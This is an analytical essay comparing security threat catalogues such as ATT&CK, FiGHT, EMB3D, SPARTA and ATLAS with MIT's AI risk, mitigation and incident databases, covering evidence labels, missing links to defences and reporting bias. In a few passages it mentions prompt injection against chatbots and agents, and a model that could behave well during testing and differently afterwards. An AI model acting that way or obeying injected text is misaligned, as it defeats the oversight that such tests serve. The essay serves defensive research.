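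After a real attack, investigators can also find out which logs recorded it, which defences failed and what the attacker did next. A defender preparing for a theoretical attack has to guess all of this, and may build a detection rule for traces that a real attacker would not leave.

The main argument against waiting is that somebody has to be attacked first. The victim then has to notice the attack, investigate it and publish the results before MITRE can use them, and MITRE updates ATT&CK only twice a year. MITRE acknowledges that the vast majority of discovered incidents are not made public, so many techniques never reach ATT&CK. A strict rule would therefore exclude some threats that attackers already pose.

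How much this delay matters depends largely on how long a defence takes to build. A company that can add a detection rule in a few days may lose little by waiting for the first report. But the manufacturer of a pump controller that will be in use for twenty years may have to choose the hardware long before anyone attacks it. If the defence needs a different chip, the first report will come too late to protect the devices already installed.

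### The late arrival of Impact

ATT&CK was late to cover destructive attacks. Until 2019, it had no tactic for attackers who wanted to destroy data or disrupt a system. MITRE explains that the earlier tactics had mainly covered attackers who wanted to steal information. MITRE added the Impact tactic because of the rise of targeted ransomware, programs that wipe disks, manipulation of financial transactions and large attacks that flood a service with traffic.

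Impact covers attacks on the integrity of information, such as changing a bank balance, and on its availability, such as overwriting the part of a disk that a computer needs to start. It also depends on the attacker's purpose, so deleting files counts as Impact if the aim is to destroy a company's data but not if the aim is to hide an intrusion.

Destructive attacks were well known by 2019. In 2012, a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, a year before MITRE created the first ATT&CK model. Two more destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017. A company that could detect every enterprise technique in the 2018 matrix would have had 100% coverage but might not have recognised a program wiping its disks. It might have noticed the attacker at an earlier step, but its coverage figure would not have shown the gap.

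ATT&CK's original purpose is a more likely reason for the late addition of Impact than the evidence rule, since there were enough public reports for MITRE to add it years earlier. MITRE built ATT&CK to find intruders who were already inside a network, and its early tactics followed the steps of stealing information. More evidence doesn't help when a threat falls outside a database's scope. A database limited to attacks on AI systems, for example, would omit a discriminatory hiring system, however many cases people reported.

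### From published research to real attacks

The evidence rule itself causes delay when researchers discover a technique before attackers do. MITRE's design paper doesn't name an example, but Process Doppelgänging is a well-known one. This technique runs malicious code while making it look as if Windows is running a legitimate file. Researchers from the security company enSilo presented it in December 2017, and by the following spring another security company, Kaspersky, had found ransomware called SynAck that used it. A catalogue that listed the technique when it was presented could have warned defenders about four months earlier than one that waited for an attack.

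Mimikatz, the password-dumping tool that Sandworm Team used in Ukraine, has a similar history. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy released it in 2011 to show a weakness in how Windows handled passwords, and it became a standard tool for red teams and criminals.

These cases show that attackers sometimes adopt published methods, but not what share of them they adopt. MITRE would need to know that share to estimate how many entries would be wasted if it listed every published method. The cases also don't show that attackers would have found the methods on their own, since publication may have made the attacks possible.

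### When there are few attacks to study

Some fields have hardly any reports to build a catalogue from. MITRE gives the example of systems that control heating, doors and other equipment in buildings. There may be little information about attacks on these systems because nobody collects it or because nobody is attacking them. A catalogue for such a field might need a lot of material from theory or red teams.

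MITRE considers it valid to apply its method to theoretical threats, but writes that the result wouldn't be an ATT&CK model. Its evidence rule therefore limits what it publishes under the ATT&CK name, and doesn't mean it considers theoretical threats worthless. MITRE has since published several catalogues that include such threats, as have other organisations, and most of these catalogues label the evidence for their entries.

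### 5G networks

MITRE's FiGHT, a catalogue of threats to 5G mobile phone networks released in September 2022, includes threats that nobody has observed. *MITRE FiGHT* (Radle, Arnoth and colleagues, 2023) explains that networks built entirely on 5G technology were still new, so there was little public information about attacks on them. FiGHT labels each technique as theoretical, a proof of concept or observed. Most were theoretical or proofs of concept when FiGHT launched, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out FiGHT to Protect 5G Networks*.

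MITRE has three main ways of finding theoretical techniques. It checks whether known ATT&CK techniques could work against 5G equipment, since much of that equipment uses the same technology as ordinary company networks. It studies the technical standards for 5G to find weak points. It also builds a simplified model of a network, chooses something an attacker might want and works backwards to a possible way in.

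For example, parts of a 5G network use digital tokens to prove that they may request information from each other. If an operator implements these tokens badly or not at all, an attacker might be able to request sensitive customer data from a central database. The attack could largely follow the procedures in the 5G standard, so analysts can identify it from documents before anyone tries it.

FiGHT also has separate fields for procedure examples, which record what a real attacker did, and implementation examples, which describe how someone could carry out the technique. Separating them prevents readers from mistaking a laboratory exercise for an incident.

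Radle and colleagues suggest using techniques differently depending on the evidence for them. An operator can use the whole catalogue to look for gaps in its defences. Rules for detecting suspicious behaviour may be more useful for techniques that somebody has at least demonstrated. A red team can test whether a theoretical technique works, so researchers can also use the tag to decide what to test next.

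### Embedded devices

MITRE's EMB3D covers embedded devices, the computers inside equipment such as cars, medical devices and water pumps. *The EMB3D Threat Model for Embedded Devices* (Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues, 2024) argues that these devices last so long that manufacturers must design them to withstand both current attacks and those they expect in future. EMB3D gives each threat one of four labels.

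| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| Observed adversarial technique | Attackers have used it against embedded devices or critical infrastructure |
| Known exploitable weakness | Attackers have exploited the same type of weakness in other systems, such as office computers or phones |
| Proof of concept | Researchers have demonstrated it under realistic conditions |
| Theoretic | Nobody has adequately shown that it would work in the real world |

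The label for known weaknesses is useful because attacks often spread from one kind of system to another. If attackers already exploit a type of programming error in office software, a medical device manufacturer has good reason to check its products for the same error. FiGHT has no separate label for such weaknesses.

To meet EMB3D's demanding standard for a proof of concept, researchers must achieve the intended effect on a realistic target and show that an attacker could obtain the necessary information. They must also make reasonable assumptions about the environment and other people's actions, and provide material that others can check, such as a recording or full documentation.

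An attack that works only some of the time, or only in a special test environment, may still count as theoretic. An attack that depends on equipment nobody has also counts. Hahn and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses a working quantum computer to break common forms of encryption. Theoretic threats also need strong support, such as a peer-reviewed paper, so nobody can add one just by imagining it.

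EMB3D also grades the maturity of its defences. Foundational mitigations are already in use on comparable devices, and intermediate ones have worked in other sectors. Leading mitigations are the strongest, but may exist only as a proof of concept. A manufacturer can see when an attack is well established but its best defence is still experimental, which ATT&CK's ungraded links don't show.

### Spacecraft

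The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the US government, publishes SPARTA, a catalogue of threats to spacecraft. The catalogue accepts techniques that have occurred in operations, worked in laboratories or exercises, or are theoretically possible, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Contribute*, its page for contributors, states that most entries are hypothetical or come from simulations and laboratory tests.

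Brandon Bailey, a senior project leader there, attributed this approach to a shortage of recorded attacks on spacecraft, according to SoS-VO's *Can These Researchers Help Defend Satellite Systems Targeted by Hackers?*. But some attacks may have gone unrecorded. The Aerospace Corporation notes that many spacecraft have no way to detect the behaviour in the catalogue.

The Aerospace Corporation's *SPARTA User Guide* describes a risk score from 1 to 25 for nearly every technique in SPARTA. The score reflects how much a technique worries the organisation's experts. SPARTA doesn't seem to label each technique with the strength of the evidence, so a reader may have to look elsewhere to find out whether anyone has tried it.

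### AI systems

MITRE added evidence labels to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in September 2025. MITRE calls them levels of technique maturity and defines three:

- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized** means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

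By these definitions, the techniques used in the facial recognition fraud against a tax authority count as realized. A red team that repeated one of them on a realistic copy of the system would add evidence but wouldn't change the technique's level.

The labels were at first a field in ATLAS's data file. In 2026, MITRE added a filter to the matrix on its website so that readers could use the labels without their own software. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, write that the filter helps users prioritise "emerging versus mature threats". A company can use it to start with attacks that have already happened, but those aren't necessarily the attacks most likely to harm it.

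The catalogues' labels are not interchangeable. An attack that researchers have shown to work in a laboratory, but only under artificial conditions, could count as a proof of concept in FiGHT and feasible in ATLAS, but only theoretic in EMB3D.

| Catalogue | Subject | Labels, from weakest to strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Company networks, phones and industrial systems | None on the entries |
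| FiGHT | 5G networks | Theoretical, proof of concept, observed |
| EMB3D | Embedded devices | Theoretic, proof of concept, known exploitable weakness, observed |
| SPARTA | Spacecraft | Apparently none, but most techniques have a risk score |
| ATLAS | AI systems | Feasible, demonstrated, realized |

Even ATLAS's lowest level requires that somebody has made the technique work. FiGHT and EMB3D have a category for threats that nobody has tested. Many of the severe risks in broader AI databases would need such a category, because researchers have argued that they could occur but can't safely or fully test them. If maintainers applied ATLAS's three levels to those risks, they would have to add a fourth or leave some entries without a level.

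### Comparing the two possible mistakes

A catalogue can leave out a threat that turns out to be real, or list one that never occurs. *Question 2*, part of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's guidance on threat modelling, separates threats that could affect a system from threats that have already affected others. A catalogue with a strict evidence rule leaves out attacks that could happen but haven't. It can also include attacks that are irrelevant to a particular reader. For example, a company that uses only Linux doesn't need to defend against a technique that works only on Windows.

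Listing a threat that isn't real wastes time and money, and it can distort measures of detection coverage. Suppose a company detects 150 of 200 listed techniques, and the maintainers add 100 theoretical ones that it can't detect. Its coverage falls from 75% to 50%, although its defences haven't changed and attackers may never use the new techniques.

Clear labels make this mistake easier to correct. The company could filter out the theoretical techniques and report 75% for the rest, or report the two groups separately. If a catalogue leaves out a real threat, its readers can't correct the omission by filtering. This is a good reason to list credible theoretical threats, provided that readers can easily separate them from observed ones.

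A database that labels theoretical threats still needs a standard for admitting them. People can imagine far more threats than anyone can check, and each entry adds to the maintainers' work. Theoretical entries are also hard to remove, because an attack that nobody has observed could still happen. EMB3D's requirement for strong supporting material is a sensible compromise. Maintainers could also record when they last reviewed a theoretical threat and which assumptions it depends on, then remove it if those assumptions turn out to be false.

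### Evidence, probability and severity

An evidence level describes what people have observed or demonstrated so far. It does not give the probability of a future attack, which also depends on what attackers want, what they can do and how well their targets defend themselves.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that attackers aren't using a technique when someone would probably have noticed and reported its use. Suppose there is a 50% chance that attackers are using a certain technique against satellites. If their use of it would have a 90% chance of being publicly reported, then a lack of reports would reduce the 50% to about 9%. If the chance of a report were only 5%, it would reduce the 50% to about 49%. The technique would be "theoretical" in both cases, even though the lack of reports would give a defender almost no evidence in the second.

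Evidence also says little about severity. The following example compares two threats to a company over ten years.

| Threat | Evidence level | Chance of a successful attack | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of an office laptop's data | Observed | 90% | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Destruction of a power plant's equipment | Theoretical | 1% | $500 million | $5 million |

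The company has much better evidence for the threat to the laptop, but its expected loss from the threat to the power plant is nearly 280 times as high. A $1 million defence that halved the chance of the equipment being destroyed would reduce the expected loss by $2.5 million, so it would be worth buying. A $50,000 defence for the laptop would cost more than it could save. The 1% estimate would be very uncertain, and a company should check how much its decision depends on it. But ignoring the threat because nobody has observed it would amount to estimating its probability as zero, which has even less support.

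SPARTA's risk scores come closer to this kind of comparison. In The Aerospace Corporation's *Notional Risk Scores*, experts rate the likelihood and impact of each technique from 1 to 5, and a five-by-five table gives the risk score for each combination. The likelihood rating reflects the attacker's motivation, the difficulty of the technique and the skill it requires, on a scale from amateur hackers to the most capable states. It does not depend directly on past incidents.

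The scores also vary with the target. Replaying recorded commands to a spacecraft scores 25 for military and other highly critical systems, 24 for civil and commercial ones, and 21 for research systems. Destroying a satellite with a missile launched from the ground scores 17, 12 and 12 for the same three groups. Such missiles can work, as several countries have shown by destroying their own satellites in tests. The lower scores presumably reflect how few attackers could use one and how seldom they would want to.

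The Aerospace Corporation acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and recommends that users adjust them for their own missions. A score of 25 is an expert judgement, but someone who sees it without an evidence label might think it means attacks are common. A database would be clearer if it recorded evidence, likelihood and impact in separate fields, and gave the reasons for any estimate not based on incidents.

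EMB3D's example of a quantum computer shows why defenders need all three. The attack is theoretical because no one is known to have a computer powerful enough to break today's common encryption. But an attacker can copy encrypted files now and keep them until such a computer exists, which could be very damaging if the files must stay secret for decades. An organisation that changes its encryption only after the first confirmed attack can't protect the files already copied. NIST published its first main standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024, before anyone had observed the attack.

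## What AI risk databases record about defences

Organisations could prepare for quantum computers because researchers had already designed encryption to replace the vulnerable kind. Someone who looks up an AI risk will want to know whether a comparable defence exists. Most AI risk databases don't include this information, although some of the documents they are based on do.

### Risks copied from published frameworks

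Researchers compile the MIT AI Risk Repository by copying risks from published classifications and filing them under common headings. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Some of the project's pages still give an older figure of about 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, which matches the April 2025 version. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

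Each entry gives the source document, a quotation with its page number, and labels from two taxonomies. A danger described in two frameworks has two entries, so the 1,725 entries cover fewer than 1,725 separate dangers.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sets out two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For example, a hiring system that learned from biased data to reject women would be an unintentional risk caused by AI after deployment, in the subdomain for unfair discrimination. A criminal who clones a relative's voice to ask for money would be an intentional risk caused by a human after deployment, in the subdomain for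 fraud.

These labels give some idea of who would have to act. Police can pursue the criminal, while the developer or the employer has to correct the hiring system. But the project's description of an entry includes no field for what they should do.

Some of the repository's source documents cover defences. One of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 is a MITRE report on public chatbots that draws on 135 real incidents. The report links its risks to mitigations and includes a protocol for implementing them. The repository takes only the risks from such reports, so readers who want the mitigations have to consult the originals.

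### A separate list of 831 measures

The same group keeps its mitigations in a separate database. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) took 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They began with documents they already knew, then followed the references and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. The 13 documents include government guidance, academic papers and California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

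The team hoped that language models would do much of the extraction. The models missed some mitigations, merged others and occasionally listed ones that weren't in the documents, so people checked the documents by hand and reviewed every classification.

Saeri and colleagues sorted the mitigations into four categories and 23 subcategories. Sixteen mitigations didn't fit any category, including "avoiding hype" and general conditions such as a company's safety culture.

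| Category | Mitigations | Share of the total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Releasing a model to a small group of users first |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Giving a safety committee the power to stop a release |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Publishing a summary of a risk assessment |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Filtering what goes into a model and what comes out |
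| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | Testifying to policymakers |

Saeri and colleagues use "mitigation" for any action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. MITRE uses it more narrowly in ATT&CK, for measures that can stop a technique. Whistleblower protection doesn't directly prevent anything, but it fits the broader definition because an employee who feels safe may report a problem before it causes harm.

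The two largest subcategories are testing and auditing, with 127 mitigations, and risk management, with 125. Together they make up 30% of the database. Many of these measures find problems without fixing them. A test may show that a model gives useful advice on making a weapon, but the risk falls only if the developer then retrains the model, restricts access to it or decides not to release it.

Risk management is also a loose category. It includes assessing whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, doing a formal hazard analysis, and updating the checks a company makes before it buys an AI product. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the project, warns that an organisation could take almost any such action and claim to be managing risk. A company that reported having "risk management" would reveal even less than one that reported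 having Execution Prevention.

### Links lost in extraction

A defender can't look up a risk in the MIT databases and find the mitigations recorded for it. Saeri and colleagues recorded an identification number, a name and a description for each mitigation. They didn't include a field for the risk it addresses, although some names and descriptions mention a risk.

The team tried to group mitigations by the risk they address. It instead arranged them by the stages of an AI system's life and by whether they act on technology or people, because more of the mitigations fit this arrangement. This was a reasonable way to build an index, but it left out information that many of the documents contained.

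| How the document relates mitigations to risks | Documents | Mitigations taken from them |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly maps them | 7 | 539 |
| Mentions risks in the mitigations' descriptions | 2 | 221 |
| Does neither | 4 | 71 |

About 65% of the mitigations came from documents that explicitly map mitigations to risks. Some of these mitigations may still lack a usable link, since a document can map some of its advice and leave the rest general. Saeri and colleagues write that many of the mitigations don't specify a risk, and they call mapping them to risks a critical next step. They could recover at least part of that mapping from documents they have already read.

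Without links, a user has to guess from the names which mitigations address a risk. Suppose a newspaper worries that its AI system will make up facts in articles. The repository has a subdomain for false or misleading information, and the mitigation database has one for content safety controls, which sounds relevant. One example there is watermarking, which marks text or images as AI-generated. A watermark would help readers identify an AI-written article, but it wouldn't show whether the article was true. The newspaper would probably do better with a measure from testing and auditing, such as measuring the system's error rate before using it.

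Links would save the newspaper time, but they can also make a difficult risk look solved. Saeri and colleagues give an example from one of their 13 documents. *The Unified Control Framework* explicitly links the risk that an AI system pursues its own goals, in conflict with human goals or values, to a control called "implement AI alignment validation system". Such a system would have to establish whether a model's goals match what people want. Researchers have partial tests for this but no dependable one, and a model could behave well during a test and differently afterwards. The control is closer to a research aim than to a defence that a company could install, but a database with yes-or-no links would show the risk as having a mitigation.

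### Why frequent advice may not be good advice

There are 127 mitigations that involve testing and only nine that involve model alignment, which means training a model to follow human values and intentions. These counts don't show that experts have more confidence in testing, because they depend heavily on how finely each document divides its advice.

Two of the 13 documents, from NIST and the British government, supplied 373 mitigations, or 45% of the total. The California bill supplied ten. A measure that NIST broke into several steps could therefore account for more mitigations than one that every other document stated once. Counting documents instead of mitigations gives different results.

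| Subcategory | Mitigations | Documents that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 |
| Safety decision frameworks | 31 | 11 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |

Data governance, which covers how a developer collects and manages data, ranks third by number of mitigations but joint twelfth by number of documents. Whistleblowers appear in the same number of documents but in about a sixth as many mitigations.

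Even a count of documents doesn't measure independent agreement. The team found some documents by following references from others, so several authors may be repeating the same recommendation. Authors may also favour actions that a company can easily adopt and an auditor can check. An annual audit meets both conditions, but a new method for training safer models may meet neither until researchers develop it further.

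Finding out whether a measure works requires comparing outcomes with and without it. Thirteen documents could recommend an untested measure, and a single good experiment could show that it fails. Saeri and colleagues say that frequency doesn't necessarily reflect a measure's importance or how widely organisations use it, and that their taxonomy doesn't evaluate effectiveness or cost. In a guide for AI assistants that answer questions about its work, the MIT AI Risk Initiative sensibly tells them to "clearly separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness", but the mitigation database has no field for that evidence.

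### Expert estimates of what mitigation could achieve

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's closest equivalent to a record of how well defences work is a set of forecasts. Its *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants can usually revise their answers after seeing what the others think. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of the 24 risk subdomains could be between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a loss such as the collapse of democratic norms.

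The experts considered one scenario in which organisations and governments add no AI-specific mitigations, and another in which they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 subdomains in the first scenario and above 10% for five in the second. Those five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The average did not fall to 5% or below for any of the 24 subdomains.

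Unlike a list of measures, these estimates show that experts expect considerable danger to remain after a reasonable effort. A database could use them to distinguish a risk with an adequate defence from one with only a partial defence. But the survey asked about a whole package of efforts, so it can't show whether audits, filters or new laws account for the expected improvement, and a company can't use it to choose among the 831 mitigations. The experts were also predicting the effects of measures, most of which nobody has tested against a catastrophe.

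### Risks, incidents and laws side by side

In April 2026, the group released the AI Risk Navigator, a website that brings its datasets together. For each of the 24 subdomains, one page shows the relevant risks from the literature, reported incidents and governance documents. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes the result as "co-location rather than synthesis", with readers left to work out the connections. Michaels was still exploring a systematic mapping between the risk and mitigation taxonomies.

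The Navigator is useful for spotting mismatches, such as a subdomain with many entries in the literature but few recorded incidents. The harm may seldom happen, or people may seldom report it. The comparison is limited because the project assigns each incident to a single domain. If a criminal steals private recordings and uses them to clone a voice, the case might appear under fraud but not under privacy.

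The governance documents come from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that collects AI laws, standards and similar documents. MIT and CSET researchers used language models to classify more than 1,000 of them. The classification covers the risks, the actors and industries concerned, the stage of an AI system's life, the technical scope, and whether a document is in force or only proposed (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

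This mapping links risks to documents that might help reduce them, which the mitigation database does not do. But a link shows only that a document addresses a subject. Most of the documents are American, and many are proposals that may never become law. Those that do become law can still fail if nobody enforces them.

The classifications are uncertain. In an earlier pilot, CSET and MIT researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and a systematic validation is still under way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* describes its findings as indicative. The project found that the models tend to classify a document as covering a risk when it only contains language about governance. This may partly explain why governance failure was among the five subdomains with the most documents in an earlier version of the map.

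That version also listed centralisation of power among the subdomains with the fewest documents. The experts in the MIT survey ranked it among the five subdomains with the most severe expected harms. The risk may be neglected, or governments may deal with it through general competition law, which an archive of documents about AI would not cover.

### ATLAS and its mitigations

MITRE's ATLAS comes much closer to showing what a defender could do because, like ATT&CK, it links mitigations to attack techniques. One mitigation is for organisations to limit what they publish about the AI in their products, since an attacker can use technical details to tailor an attack. ATLAS links this to the technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, and includes a note on how the mitigation applies.

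ATLAS has grown quickly. According to MITRE, it had 26 mitigations, 33 case studies, and 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies by May 2026. The training company EC-Council gives later totals of 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques, excluding sub-techniques, in November 2025. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so any total soon goes out of date.

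If those figures are right, ATLAS has about five attack entries for each mitigation, compared with 16 in ATT&CK's enterprise matrix. ATLAS has a narrower subject, and its editors may have divided the defences more finely, so the lower ratio doesn't show that AI systems are easier to defend.

MITRE's release totals also leave out the number of techniques without any mitigation. A reader can calculate it from the data file, but the result would be as ambiguous as the same count for ATT&CK. It would also exclude techniques whose listed mitigations are known to be incomplete. For prompt injection, for example, ATLAS lists guardrails that check a model's input and output text, which can block many attacks but not all.

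ATLAS connects defences to real events. OpenClaw is an AI agent that can carry out tasks across a user's computer systems without constant supervision. When security researchers reported incidents involving it, MITRE quickly investigated them. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* maps the threats to ATLAS techniques and identifies mitigations for them. A company that uses a similar agent can start from these incidents and find advice for each step of an attack. The advice is still a judgement about what should help, unless somebody repeats the attack with the mitigation in place.

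MITRE has begun to make such repetition easier. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that simulate attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Testers can choose the model and could use the scripts to measure how much a chatbot's guardrails reduce the attack's success rate. MITRE plans to release the initial code publicly.

### What limits the known defences

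*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems, also covers mitigations. When NIST announced the 2024 edition, it warned that there was no foolproof way yet to protect AI systems from manipulation. A revised edition followed in March 2025.

Image recognition shows the difficulty. An attacker can make a model misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. One defence, adversarial training, adds such pictures to the training data with the correct labels. This usually makes the model harder to fool with the kinds of changes its developers included, but often a little less accurate on ordinary pictures. An attacker can then look for a different kind of change.

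Other methods provide a mathematical guarantee, but only under stated conditions. For instance, researchers might prove that a model's answer for a particular picture can't change as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1%. This guarantee gives no protection against a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker changes some pixels by far more than 1%.

A database entry for a partial defence like these would need to record the attacks it has resisted, the test conditions and any loss of accuracy. It would also need to record whether the testers designed new attacks specifically to defeat the defence, because a defence tested only against older attacks may look much stronger than it is.

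### Incident records and a comparison

Incident collections could supply some of the missing evidence, since investigators can sometimes establish which safeguards were in place and how they failed. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies reported incidents by risk domain, cause, date, alleged developer, the people affected and the type and severity of harm. It also covers effects on national security, but lists no category for safeguards. A user could count fraud incidents, but couldn't tell whether the victims had no protection or had protection that failed.

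MITRE also runs AI Incident Sharing, a scheme in which trusted contributors exchange anonymised data. MITRE (2024) argues that details of the affected system, the attacker and how the victim detected the incident can be vital for improving defences. These details are closer to what a defender needs, but anyone outside the group has to wait for MITRE to publish what it learns.

The table compares the tracker with the other main databases. Only ATT&CK's matrix for industrial control systems has an explicit category for weak or missing defences, and none of the databases has a standard field for how well a defence works.

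| | ATT&CK | ATLAS | MIT AI Risk Repository | MIT mitigation database | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of entry | Attack technique | Attack technique against AI systems | Risk, as one framework describes it | Measure, as one document describes it | Reported incident |
| Rule for inclusion | Usually reported use by attackers, with exceptions | At least shown to work in research | Appears in one of 74 frameworks | Appears in one of 13 documents and meets the definition | Someone has reported the event |
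| Evidence label | None on the entries | Feasible, demonstrated or realized | None, but quotes the source | None, but cites the source | None listed |
| Link between threats and mitigations | Yes, with a note | Yes, with a note | No | No | No |
| Record of effectiveness | No | No | No | No | No |
| Way to record "no known defence" | Only in the industrial matrix; elsewhere an empty field | Apparently none | None | None | None |

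## Who supplies the entries, and what they gain

Adding a field for failed safeguards to an AI incident database would achieve little unless people who knew about the failures filled it in. The maintainers of a threat catalogue see few attacks themselves, so they rely on other people to notice threats, investigate them and publish the findings. Those people usually have reasons to report some threats and ignore others.

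### From an attack to an entry

At least four parties can keep an attack out of ATT&CK. The victim may not notice it, or may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits and lost customers. The security company that investigates may work out only part of what happened, or its contract may forbid it to discuss the case. Whoever decides what the company publishes may consider the attack too ordinary to interest readers. MITRE may judge the report unreliable or think it adds nothing new.

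MITRE describes its role as collecting, prioritising and curating what others send. Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK's information about groups of attackers often comes from security vendors' blogs. They also accept personal blogs and social media posts if the information seems reliable. They want readers to be able to trace each claim to a public source, and they refuse leaked or classified material from any company or government. ATT&CK therefore can't cite what an intelligence agency knows about an attack if that knowledge is classified.

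MITRE's analysts judge a public report by asking whether the source has been right before, whether other sources agree, and whether the analysis states its evidence and gaps. They also ask whether other analysts widely use and respect the source, and whether it contains spelling or grammatical errors. These tests are sensible, but an established company will pass them more easily than a small charity describing its first attack in a second language.

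Losses at the early steps can distort the record even if the publisher and the curator treat everyone alike. Suppose attackers use one technique 1,000 times against large companies and a second technique 1,000 times against small charities.

| Stage | Large companies | Small charities |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses the technique | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The victim notices | 500 | 200 |
| Somebody investigates and identifies the technique | 300 | 10 |
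| Somebody publishes a report | 30 | 1 |

Publishers release a tenth of the investigations in both columns, yet a curator who sees only the last row will think the first technique is 30 times as common. The curator would probably list both techniques, since one good report can justify an entry. The distortion therefore affects estimates of how often attackers use each technique more than it affects the list itself. But the list can also miss techniques. If each attack on a charity has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a report, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attacks lead to none.

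MITRE's shortage of reports on Linux and Mac computers could have the same cause, if fewer people watch them than watch Windows computers.

### What each observer sees

*Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, by the security research firm Cyentia, shows how much the range of recorded techniques depends on who reports them. It combined 22 public sources of statistics on ATT&CK techniques from 2022 and 2023. Among these sources, companies that run other organisations' security or investigate break-ins reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated data or public information.

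These companies probably report three times as many techniques because an investigator follows an intruder from one step to the next, while an automated product reports only the events it recognises. Attackers probably don't use that many more techniques against these companies' clients.

In ATT&CK, 36% of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques appear in none of the 22 sources. Attackers may rarely use them, or the sources may have been unable to see them. Some analysts may also have recorded only the broader technique rather than the sub-technique. A defender who treats an unmentioned technique as safe to ignore is assuming, without evidence, that attackers rarely use it.

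MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense tried to get a more balanced picture by pooling data. Its Sightings project analysed more than a million security events from a 26-month period, working with organisations including Fortinet, Verizon Business, JP Morgan Chase and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. The number of events reduces chance variation and the range of contributors reduces the influence of any one of them, but the pooled data still omits any technique that all the contributors' tools miss.

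The Center acknowledges that software generated most of the events and that nobody checked them by hand. It also notes that contributors could leave out details such as the region, and that analysts, like the makers of detection rules, sometimes label the same event differently. It warns that changes over time may reflect defenders' ability to detect a technique more than attackers' use of it.

Suppose that in March a vendor releases a better rule for detecting password dumping. Sightings will rise that month even if attackers do nothing new. If defenders respond to the rise by writing more rules for password dumping, they will see still more of it, while a technique that nobody can detect stays at zero sightings.

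### Victims who can't pay

In October 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that somebody had infected Omar Abdulaziz's phone with Pegasus, a commercial spyware product. Abdulaziz was a Saudi dissident and student in Canada who made satirical videos. Citizen Lab found the infection because it was studying how governments used such spyware against their critics.

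Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, collected all the public reports they could find on targeted digital attacks between 2009 and 2018 to see how often security companies report on victims like Abdulaziz. Companies had published 629 of the reports and independent research centres 71. Of the company reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, and only 22 made it their main subject. Eight followed the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although the number of countries where Citizen Lab had detected the servers behind such spyware grew from 12 in 2012 to 51 in 2018.

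Nobody knows what share of all attacks is aimed at civil society, so the 13% alone doesn't prove neglect. Data on one group of attackers, APT28, provide stronger evidence. In one phishing campaign that Citizen Lab linked to the group, civil society made up 21% of the targets and governments 24%. The company SecureWorks found 36% for civil society in another APT28 campaign. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority.

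Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay attribute the pattern to marketing. Security companies give away some of their findings to attract customers for their paid reports and protection. One researcher, then at the company Kaspersky, wrote that the intended purpose was "a PR-coup". An attack is more likely to make a good advertisement if it involves an unusual method, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. Charities are seldom prominent, and attackers seldom need unusual methods against them because cheap, familiar ones can defeat their weak defences. Few charities can afford to become customers.

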